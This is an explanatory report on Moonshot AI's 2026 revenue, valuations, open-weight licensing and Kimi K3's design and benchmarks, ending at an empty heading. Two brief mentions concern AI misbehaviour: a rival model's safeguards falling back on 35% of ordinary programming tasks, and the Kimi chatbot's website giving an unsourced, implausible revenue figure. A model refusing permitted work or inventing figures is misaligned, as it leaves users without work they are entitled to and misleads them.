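# Moonshot AI's revenue, Kimi K3 and the losses of open-weight model businesses in 2026

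## Moonshot AI and how an open-weight company earns and spends

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi chatbot and the large language models behind it, which read and write text. The computer scientist Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and its investors include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Since July 2025 Moonshot has published the weights of its main models, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt the models. It also sells access to them. In June 2026 it told investors that its revenue was running at $300 million a year. In July it released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model, and by October investors valued the company at about $50 billion.

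Observers disagree about whether an open-weight company like Moonshot can earn back what it spends. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, reported the company's July fundraising and added that "open-weight AI loses money". The answer depends largely on who gets paid when a customer uses a model that is free to download.

### From chatbot to open weights

Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta. He started Moonshot with three fellow graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of them a former bandmate. The company's Chinese name means Dark Side of the Moon, after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is the name Yang uses in English (The Wire China, 2025).

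The chatbot launched in October 2023. Its selling point was that it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a whole contract or financial filing. Five months later, it could take in two million. Alibaba and the venture capital firm HongShan led a $1 billion investment in Moonshot in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising that year, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

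DeepSeek, a rival from Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was cheap to use, its weights were free to download, and many chatbot users switched to it. Kimi had ranked third among Chinese AI apps by monthly users in August 2024, but it had fallen to seventh by June 2025, according to Reuters (2025). Sacra estimates that Kimi's monthly users fell 55%, from more than 20 million to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025. The Wire China cites 50 million users worldwide across web and app in August 2025, almost certainly a different measure. Because the user counts are unreliable, the fall in rank is safer evidence that Kimi lost ground.

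Moonshot cut its advertising and began releasing open models, having until then kept its main models private. It released a few small ones in the spring of 2025 and then, on 11 July, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (the trained numbers in a model, whose count measures its size). Moonshot's own engineers say K2 drew heavily on DeepSeek's published model, so the company benefited from open weights before it became a major contributor.

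K2 was cheap and good at programming and multi-step tasks. According to The Wire China, Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens in September 2025, while OpenAI charged $11.25 for its standard model. Developers measure and price text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. KrASIA dates the commercial start of K2 to October, and cites a letter in which Yang told staff that overseas revenue from software developers had quadrupled since November. Moonshot ended the year with a $500 million investment and more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the bank. Yang wrote that the company was in no hurry to list on a stock exchange, according to DoNews' *Kimi*, a running file of Chinese news items on the company, but Moonshot was studying a listing within three months.

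### Open weights, open source and closed models

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. They hold most of what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers use these closed models through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software send requests. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off, while a developer that publishes its weights can do these things only on its own service.

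News reports often call Moonshot's models "open source", and so does the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The term comes from software, where it has a stricter meaning. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write, and an open-source licence lets anyone run, study, change and share it. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) traces the history of these "four freedoms" to the 1980s. An outsider who has the source code of the Linux operating system can rebuild the working program from scratch.

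An outsider can run a language model from its weights and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), but cannot rebuild it, because the weights do not reveal the data or methods that produced them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore does not consider open weights alone to be open source. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. It does not require every training document, since privacy or copyright law may forbid sharing some of them. Few well-known models meet the definition. The Initiative's volunteers approved OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and rejected Meta's Llama 2.

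*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes K2's licence as a modified version of the MIT License, one of the most permissive in software, with an added requirement that very large commercial users credit the model. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* classifies K2 as open-weight but not open-source, despite its MIT branding. K3's licence has stricter conditions than K2's.

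### Four ways to reach a model, and who gets paid

In a made-up example, a customer buys $100 worth of answers from an open-weight model, and the chips and electricity to produce them cost $60. How much the model's developer earns from that sale depends heavily on the route through which the customer buys.

The customer can buy directly from the developer. Moonshot sells monthly subscriptions to Kimi's apps, priced at $19 to $199 outside China as of October 2026, according to Sacra. It also sells API access, priced by the token, to companies that build Kimi into their own software. In this case Moonshot receives the whole $100, pays the $60, and has $40 left for salaries, research and the next model. Developers of closed models earn money the same way.

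Many large companies would rather buy from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where they already have a contract and rent computers. The cloud company runs its own copy of the weights, collects the $100 and pays the $60 in costs. Moonshot gets nothing unless the licence or a separate agreement entitles it to a revenue share, which is a percentage of the cloud company's sales of the model. At 20%, Moonshot would receive $20, half the $40 it would have kept from a direct sale, without needing its own chips.

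Specialist hosting companies do much the same on a smaller scale. Fireworks AI and Together AI both run standard or customized Kimi models for customers who want a particular speed, price or way of handling data. These firms did not pay to develop the model, so their only significant costs are "GPUs and energy", according to an industry executive quoted in Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. GPUs are the chips that run AI models. A host can therefore charge less than the developer for the developer's own model. Sacra reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller platforms.

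Finally, a customer can install the weights on its own machines (on-premise deployment), which suits organizations that want to keep their data in-house. The customer pays for chips, electricity and staff instead of paying per token. The developer earns a fee only if the customer hires it to set up the system. Moonshot's engineers do this for clients such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud, and DeepSeek has reportedly done similar work for Chinese public bodies. The largest models need so much hardware that few customers can deploy them without help.

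A shortage of chips is one reason a company would accept being paid on some routes to its model and not on others. US export controls limit what Chinese laboratories can buy, and Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi even if they all came to it directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scientific American that publishing the weights "unlock[s] all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have already built. Companies also hope that people who first use the model elsewhere will later pay for the developer's own products. Meinhardt and colleagues call this indirect monetization and consider its long-term prospects uncertain. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

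Outsiders also cannot fully measure how much people use an open-weight model, because users can run copies on their own machines without reporting their use. Moonshot's revenue reflects only the use it charges for, which may be a small part of Kimi's total use.

### Costs, losses and valuations

Training a model is a one-off cost that covers chips, data and researchers, including failed experiments, and does not depend on how many people use the model. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, adds a cost with every answer. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, days after K3's launch, because demand for inference had overwhelmed its computers.

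A developer that earns $5 million a month from January to June and $10 million a month from July to December has revenue of $90 million for the year. In December, it can announce **annualized revenue** of $120 million, the latest month multiplied by twelve. Companies often call this ARR, for annual recurring revenue. It forecasts the next year only if customers keep spending at the same rate, and customers who pay by the token can stop at any time, so the description of it as "a gauge of future sales" in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) is generous. According to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*, Moonshot reported annualized revenue of $300 million to investors in mid-June.

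Inference costs the imaginary company $54 million over the year, leaving $36 million, or a **gross margin** of 40% of revenue. Gross margin doesn't include training costs. If the company's latest model cost $60 million to train, it has to sell $150 million worth of answers at that margin to recover the money before customers leave for a better model, which may happen soon. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July, and K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), in October. Each training run is paid for once, but a company that keeps releasing new models has to keep paying for new runs.

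Suppose research, training, marketing and everything else cost $126 million in the same year. After subtracting the $36 million, the company has a loss of $90 million. The official loss may be much larger. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which give them special rights such as getting their money back first, and accounting rules can treat those shares as a debt that grows when the company's valuation rises. If that debt grows by $200 million, the company reports a **net loss** of $290 million, even though it hasn't paid out the extra $200 million. The **adjusted loss** leaves out such items and is $90 million. The adjusted loss equals the company's revenue, while the net loss is more than three times its revenue. The adjusted figure is often the better guide to how much cash a business uses, but the company chooses what to leave out.

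Valuations can also be stated before or after new investment. If investors agree that the company is worth $1 billion and then put in $200 million, its **pre-money valuation** is $1 billion, its **post-money valuation** is $1.2 billion, and the new investors own a sixth of it. The **revenue multiple** is the valuation divided by annualized revenue, here $1.2 billion over $120 million, or 10. Using the $90 million the company actually earned that year, the multiple would be above 13.

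Headlines seldom distinguish pre-money from post-money valuations. The $30 billion in TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) is a pre-money figure. The $50 billion in TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) seems to be one too, since an earlier story, ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), reported that Moonshot was approaching investors at $50 billion pre-money. The $45.2 billion in the ChinaTechNews.com headline is in Singapore dollars; the valuation was US$35 billion.

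### Moonshot's 2026 in dates

Moonshot has published no audited accounts, and most of its figures for 2026 come from unnamed people close to its fundraising. An initial public offering (IPO) would require it to issue a prospectus with audited results. It has applied for one in Hong Kong, but confidentially, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) adds that Moonshot had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China to satisfy regulators. The company may also list in Shanghai, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). By November it was winding up its Cayman Islands holding company, as Seyfferth reported in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*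 (2026).

Where the table gives the day of a funding or listing report, the event itself may have come slightly earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 with open weights | DoNews |
| 24 February | Report of more than $700 million in new funding, at a valuation of $10–12 billion | DoNews |
| 14 March | Report of a further $1 billion round, at a valuation of $18 billion | DoNews |
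| 26 March | Report that Moonshot is studying a Hong Kong listing | DoNews |
| April | Annualized revenue reaches $200 million | ChinaTechNews.com |
| 6 May | Report of a $2 billion round nearing completion, at more than $20 billion post-money | DoNews |
| 8 June | Report of a new round at $30 billion pre-money | TechNode |
| Mid-June | Annualized revenue passes $300 million | TMTPost |
| 30 June | Report that the pre-money valuation for the new round is $31.5 billion | TMTPost |
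| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | Beijing Municipal Government |
| 19 July | Moonshot halts new subscriptions for lack of computing capacity | Caixin |
| 20 July | Report that Moonshot has asked shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing | ChinaTechNews.com |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | ChinaTechNews.com |
| 29 July | Report that Moonshot has raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation | ChinaTechNews.com |
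| 5 August | Report that a pre-IPO round has opened at $50 billion | TechNode |
| August | Annualized revenue is about $1 billion | Sacra |
| 3 September | Report of a confidential listing application in Hong Kong | TechNode |
| 10 September | Report of a possible second listing in Shanghai | Ruberry |
| October | The round at about $50 billion reportedly closes | Sacra |
| 23 October | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3.1 Pro and sets 4 November for publishing its weights | Franzen |
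| 14 November | Report that Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company | Seyfferth |

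## Moonshot's $300 million of annualized revenue in June 2026

In mid-June 2026 Moonshot's revenue was about $25 million a month, or $300 million annualized. Moonshot gave the unaudited $300 million figure to prospective investors.

### Where the figure came from

The number became public on 30 June. TMTPost carried a report from the STAR Market Daily, a Shanghai financial newspaper, just after 1 p.m. Less than two hours later, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) gave nearly the same account in the National Business Daily. Both reports cite people at institutions close to Kimi, who said Moonshot had disclosed the number in talks about its new funding round. Some sentences in the two reports are almost identical, so they probably come from a single source.

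Bloomberg reported the figure in July, again citing unnamed people. ChinaTechNews.com reposted the story as *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, which adds that Moonshot decided the time was right to list once revenue had reached that level, and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Several writers then repeated the number in English, including Stanciuc (2026) in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. All the articles that give the figure, possibly dozens, seem to rely on what Moonshot told its investors.

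None of these reports gives the period that Moonshot multiplied up. It may have used the latest full month or something shorter.

### The figures before and since

Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). TechNode attributes that figure, and the $200 million for April, to a partner at Longzhu, Meituan's investment arm. Fortune (2026) cites a statement from Moonshot's financial adviser for the $200 million. Neither the partner nor the adviser is disinterested, since Meituan led the $2 billion investment in Moonshot in May, as Quartz (2026) noted, and a financial adviser's job is to help its client raise money.

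In September Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had told investors its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion in August and that it was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) summarizes the story in Chinese. According to some of Bloomberg's sources, Moonshot expects its pace of sales to double again as consumer and business demand grows for Kimi subscriptions and the models it hosts.

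| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Where it comes from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | More than $100 million | People familiar with the matter; a partner at Longzhu | CnTechPost, TechNode |
| April | $200 million | The same partner; Moonshot's financial adviser | TechNode, Fortune |
| Mid-June | More than $300 million | Moonshot's disclosure in funding talks | TMTPost, 李 |
| August | More than $1 billion | People familiar with what Moonshot told investors | 杨 |
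| End of December | $2 billion | Moonshot's target | 杨 |

Each of these figures came out while Moonshot was raising money. They may be accurate, but a company that can choose when to share its revenue can also choose not to report a bad month.

In July, the investment bank Nomura estimated Moonshot's annualized revenue at $400–500 million for mid-year and $1 billion for year-end, according to *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市* (杨, 2026). The mid-year estimate is well above what Moonshot reported for mid-June. The year-end estimate was too low, if Moonshot's August figure is right.

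No new figure has come out since August. DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026) still cited the $1 billion on 13 October, as did Sacra in late November. Moonshot plans to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026), and the first audited figures should come with the listing.

### Which models earned the money

K3 can't account for the June figure, because Moonshot released the model on 16 July, a month after its annualized revenue had passed $300 million. (TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) dates the release to 17 July, perhaps because of the time difference.) Some accounts still credit K3, including Curry's *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (2026). The mistake is easy to make because Bloomberg's story about the June figure appeared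 within days of K3's launch and discussed both.

The revenue came from earlier models. Moonshot released K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). K2.5 was the first to bring in large sums. CnTechPost reports that API customers quickly used up Moonshot's available capacity, and that some companies made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

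Moonshot also benefited from the popularity in China of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. An agent may send the model dozens of requests to finish one task, so its users use far more tokens than people who chat. Kimi was cheap and capable enough to be a practical model for OpenClaw.

Moonshot's annualized revenue reached $200 million in the month it released K2.6 and $300 million about two months later. Fortune names some of the companies that used its models. The delivery company DoorDash gave K2.6 its "lower-level work". Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and the AI company Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate some of the training data for a new model. These companies may not have paid Moonshot, since they could run the open-weight models themselves or use a hosting company.

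Part of the growth came from higher prices. TMTPost attributes the rise mainly to developers' use of the API, but adds that Moonshot had raised its prices as its models improved. In an article on the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, Jiemian noted that model companies had raised prices in 2026 because computing power had become more expensive. Nobody has published how much of the increase from $100 million to $300 million came from price and how much from use. The split matters for profit because if Moonshot charges 20% more when its chips cost 20% more, its revenue rises but its gross margin doesn't change.

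K3's large effect on revenue shows up in the August figure, not the June one. Quartz, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that daily revenue rose at least sixfold in the first days after the launch.

### Did 20 days bring in more than all of 2025?

People familiar with Moonshot's business said that K2.5 had earned more in 20 days than the company had earned in all of 2025. TechNode (2026) reported the claim on 24 February in an item about Moonshot's latest funding round.

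Moonshot has not published its 2025 revenue, so the claim can only be compared with the company's other figures. A rate of $100 million a year is about $5.5 million over 20 days. Moonshot did not pass that rate until early March, after the 20 days were over, so K2.5 probably earned less than $5.5 million in that time. If both claims are true, Moonshot's 2025 revenue was also below $5.5 million.

That is very little for a company with at least nine million monthly users. About 24,000 people paying $19 a month, the price of the cheapest international subscription in October 2026, would bring in the same amount in a year. The figure is possible because most people used Kimi for free and Moonshot had charged for K2 only since the autumn.

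The sources may also have been counting cash received rather than revenue. If a customer pays $10 million in advance, the company can book it as revenue only as the customer uses the service. Some of Moonshot's customers offered large prepayments after K2.5 came out, so its receipts in those 20 days could have been several times $5.5 million. In that case, revenue for 2025 could have been higher too.

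An unsourced answer on the Kimi chatbot's own website deserves no weight as evidence of Moonshot's 2025 revenue, which it puts at $240 million by November. Chatbots often make up numbers like this one. To exceed $240 million in 20 days, K2.5 would have had to earn $12 million a day, or $4.4 billion a year, which is more than 40 times the $100 million annual rate Moonshot reported in March. Even without the 20-day comparison, the figure is hard to reconcile with the March rate, which would have been a steep fall.

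The 20-day claim is therefore better evidence that Moonshot earned little in 2025 than that it earned a lot in February. Any growth rate measured from 2025 will look very high because revenue that year was so low.

### API sales, subscriptions and customers abroad

The API brought in more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue in June, and its share was rising, according to both reports of 30 June. Moonshot itself disclosed a share of about 70% in July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). At 70% of $300 million, the API would bring in $210 million a year, or $17.5 million a month. Everything else, mainly subscriptions to Kimi's apps, would bring in at most $90 million a year, or $7.5 million a month.

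TechNode reported in February that Moonshot's overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue, but nobody has published the exact share. Sacra reports that more than 70% of new users came from abroad after K3's launch. Many of those users pay nothing, so this figure can't be used as an estimate of overseas revenue share.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in a speech in June that API revenue and the number of paying users overseas had each grown 400%, according to 李. He added that Kimi was available in more than 200 countries and regions, and that internet, finance, manufacturing, education and healthcare companies were becoming important customers.

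Growth of 400% means becoming five times as large, but people often use the phrase for a fourfold increase. Jiemian's summary described the growth in users as fourfold and the growth in the API as 400%. The accounts of the speech also omit the starting date. Moonshot had made similar claims before. KrASIA reported that the number of paying users worldwide quadrupled within days of K2.5's release, and that overseas API revenue had already quadrupled in late 2025. Huang may have been repeating those claims or describing further growth.

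If API revenue grew fivefold to $210 million a year in June, it started from $42 million. Moonshot's total was about $100 million in early March, so the API could have been at $42 million around then or somewhat earlier. Fivefold growth since the beginning of the year is therefore plausible. It would be a modest claim for growth since mid-2025, when Moonshot was earning very little.

### Why critics object to "recurring"

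ARR has two meanings, as 晚点LatePost explains. The older is annual recurring revenue, which software companies use for subscriptions. Their customers pay about the same amount every month, and the company knows from experience how many will renew, so it can forecast next year's sales fairly well. The newer is annual run rate, which counts all revenue, including API use and even one-off projects. Anthropic's published figures are run rates. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, have not made clear which they mean.

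Reports on Moonshot usually spell out ARR as annual recurring revenue, and 杨's article on the possible Shanghai listing defines it as a month's subscription income converted to a full year. But if the API brought in more than 70% of the $300 million, less than $90 million was recurring subscription revenue. Moonshot's figure must therefore be a run rate that includes API revenue.

API sales can fall without a single customer leaving. A Kimi subscriber on the $39 monthly plan pays the same amount however much they use it, until they cancel, while the bill of a company that pays by the token changes with its usage. Suppose a company spent $100,000 on the API in June, which adds $1.2 million to Moonshot's annualized revenue. If it then sends shorter texts or moves half of its requests to a cheaper model, and its July bill drops to $50,000, Moonshot's annualized revenue falls by $600,000.

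Price cuts have the same effect. DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026) reported that on 11 September Moonshot made K2.8 Preview, a model that comes close to K3 at half the price, generally available. A customer who moves from K3 to K2.8 and changes nothing else pays half as much, so Moonshot has to sell that customer twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

虎嗅's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026) calls Moonshot's revenue inherently fragile because API customers can switch very easily. Sacra similarly notes that companies find business software, which they build into their work, harder to replace than the model underneath it. Sacra also notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had overtaken K3 in tests by November. All developers who sell through an API face this risk, but open weights add to it because a Moonshot customer can move to a hosting company and keep using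 the same model, without testing whether a different one works as well.

Annualized revenue also depends on the period chosen. Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, wrote on social media on 18 July that enterprise ARR had multiplied since K3's launch and had just had its biggest one-day increase ever, according to 晚点LatePost. K3 had been out for two days at most, so nobody could have known yet whether that revenue would recur the next month, let alone for a year.

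Two accurate annualized revenue figures can differ widely depending on the period used. Moonshot's daily revenue rose sixfold after K3's launch. If it was still earning at its June rate just before the launch, six times that rate comes to $1.8 billion a year. The figure it gave investors for August was a little over half that. The first rush may have faded, or the launch days may have included many new subscribers who each paid for a whole month at once, until Moonshot stopped accepting them on 19 July. Moonshot could have reported a larger figure by annualizing its revenue from the third week of July.

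According to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, a Financial Times article on 27 August found that AI companies' annualized revenues were becoming harder to compare, because usage-based income fluctuates and companies annualize revenue from different periods. 钛媒体 adds that the two kinds of ARR may be nearly the same for an established software company but can differ widely for a fast-changing company that charges by use.

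A run rate is still useful because Moonshot earned so little in 2025 that an investor could infer almost nothing about its size in June 2026 from the previous year's revenue. Some of its API income is also more secure than the billing method suggests, since customers who have committed tens of millions of dollars in advance can't simply leave. Subscriptions aren't entirely safe either, because monthly subscribers can cancel any month. The problem is the word "recurring", which leads readers to expect the stability of a software subscription.

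### What Moonshot might earn in calendar 2026

Even if Moonshot reaches its target of $2 billion in annualized revenue in December, its revenue for 2026 will be far lower. We can roughly estimate the year's total by assuming that revenue grew in a straight line between the reported figures.

The table below is an interpolation. Moonshot has not reported any of the amounts in the last column. The days in March, April and August are guesses, the starting point of zero on 1 January is a simplification, and the last row assumes the company meets its target.

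| Period in 2026 | Annualized revenue, start to end | Average | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 5 March | $0 to $100 million | $50 million | 63 | $9 million |
| 5 March to 15 April | $100 million to $200 million | $150 million | 41 | $17 million |
| 15 April to 15 June | $200 million to $300 million | $250 million | 61 | $42 million |
| 15 June to 15 August | $300 million to $1 billion | $650 million | 61 | $109 million |
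| 15 August to 31 December | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 138 | $567 million |
| **Whole year** | | | | **about $740 million** |

Each estimate is the average annualized revenue for a period, multiplied by the number of days in it and divided by 365. From mid-April to mid-June, for example, Moonshot earned at an average rate of $250 million a year for 61 days, which comes to $42 million.

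The straight line is least realistic between June and August, because K3 came out in the middle of that period. If revenue stayed at the June rate until 16 July and then began to climb, the year's total would fall to about $710 million. Assuming revenue above zero at the start of January would add a few million dollars at most.

More than three-quarters of the $740 million comes from the last row, and the only evidence for that row is one figure from August and a target. If revenue stayed at the August rate for the rest of the year instead of doubling, Moonshot would earn about $550 million in 2026. The same method gives revenue of about $80 million for the first half of the year, which ended on the day the $300 million figure became public.

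## What Kimi K3 costs to build, run and buy

Moonshot can expect to earn most of its 2026 revenue after the July launch of Kimi K3. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, and a larger model costs more to run. How much of the new revenue Moonshot keeps depends on K3's design, its price and how many chips the company can get.

### How K3's design affects its running costs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). It can take in a million tokens at once, the length of seven or eight novels. The download is about 1.56 terabytes.

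K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. If K3 used all its parameters, each token would take about 27 times as much arithmetic.

Before Moonshot published the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) estimated that K3 used 50 billion parameters per token, or 16/896 of the total. The true number is about 104 billion. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives dimensions for an expert that imply 33 million parameters. Each token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which adds up to 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion or so are in parts of the model that every token passes through.

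K3 therefore needs more computation per token than its open-weight rivals. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and K2 used 32.6 billion, according to a newsletter's summary of the report, *Kimi K3*. Other things being equal, a K3 token takes about twice as much computation as a V4 Pro token and three times as much as a K2 token.

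The experts reduce the arithmetic needed for each token but not the memory, because the router may choose any expert for the next token, so all of them have to stay loaded in the chips' memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format in training, the weights would fill 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis by 腾讯科技, the technology desk of Tencent's news service. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights rounded to four bits, which reduces them to 1.56 terabytes, the size of the download.

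That is still too much for most machines. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Either set has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights and users' conversations. An older machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 0.64 terabytes, so an operator would need three such machines just to load the weights.

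K3 is also expensive to run when it has only a few users. A chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and fetching an expert takes the same time whether the chip then uses it for one token or a hundred. Operators therefore process many users' tokens together in a batch. Each token goes to 16 of K3's 896 experts, so if 64 users are each generating a token, an expert receives only 1.1 tokens on average. Raising that average to 100 takes 5,600 users.

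Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), therefore recommends running the model on 64 or more closely linked chips. Each chip then holds a few of the experts and serves tokens from all users, but the chips must send tokens back and forth in every layer. K3 limits this traffic by halving the size of each token's data before sending it out, so 16 experts receive as much data as eight did in K2. Total traffic is still higher than in K2 because K3 has 92 layers of experts, up from about 60.

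A customer with a single machine can run K3, but will probably pay more per token than Moonshot or a large cloud company with thousands of simultaneous users. That gives Moonshot some protection from customers who might download the weights and leave, but none from the cloud companies.

Long texts also raise the cost. Standard attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the work. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, so doubling the text only doubles the work. The memory loses details, which the other 24 layers recover with standard attention. *Kimi K3*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests how fast chips run models, cites Moonshot's claim that Kimi Delta Attention lets K3 generate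 text up to 6.3 times faster when its context window is full.

The more efficient attention complicates caching, which saves money when a customer sends the same text repeatedly. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and the operator can avoid most of the work of processing it again by keeping the earlier calculations. Standard attention stores separate data for each token, so the software can reuse as much as it needs. K3 overwrites its fixed-size memory as it processes text, so the software has to save copies along the way. vLLM (2026) called this the hardest part of supporting K3.

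Moonshot wrote code for the problem and gave it to vLLM, where any hosting company can use it. It also released FlashKDA, which makes K3's attention 1.72 to 2.22 times faster at reading input on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to the company's Chinese announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*. Competitors who host K3 get some of Moonshot's engineering work free along with the weights.

### How good K3 and K3.1 Pro are

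K3 scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and ranked fourth in the world when Moonshot published the weights, according to 吕 (2026) in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*. It was also the first open-weight model to lead WebDev Arena, where people compare websites without knowing which AI model built each one.

Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card has results for all three.

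| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Very hard programming | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

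K3 does better in programming than in science. Its lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon may not be real, because Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It starts from the same base model as K3 and adds much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scores 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3. The weights were available by early December.

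K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) places it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the same score but ranks the model fourth of 215, perhaps because the list counts some models more than once. K3 had scored higher, at 57.1, on version 4.1 of the index. Since Moonshot reports gains in every area, Artificial Analysis had probably moved to a harder version by October.

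Some gaps are larger than they appear in the index. A Korean developers' forum post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), notes that K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 on a hard subset of Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.8 for a leading closed model. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to recreate whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from the training data because it planned to release the weights, and the score on its internal test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. A company that keeps its weights private can restrict such abilities on its own servers and still sell them to customers it trusts.

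### The price of a token

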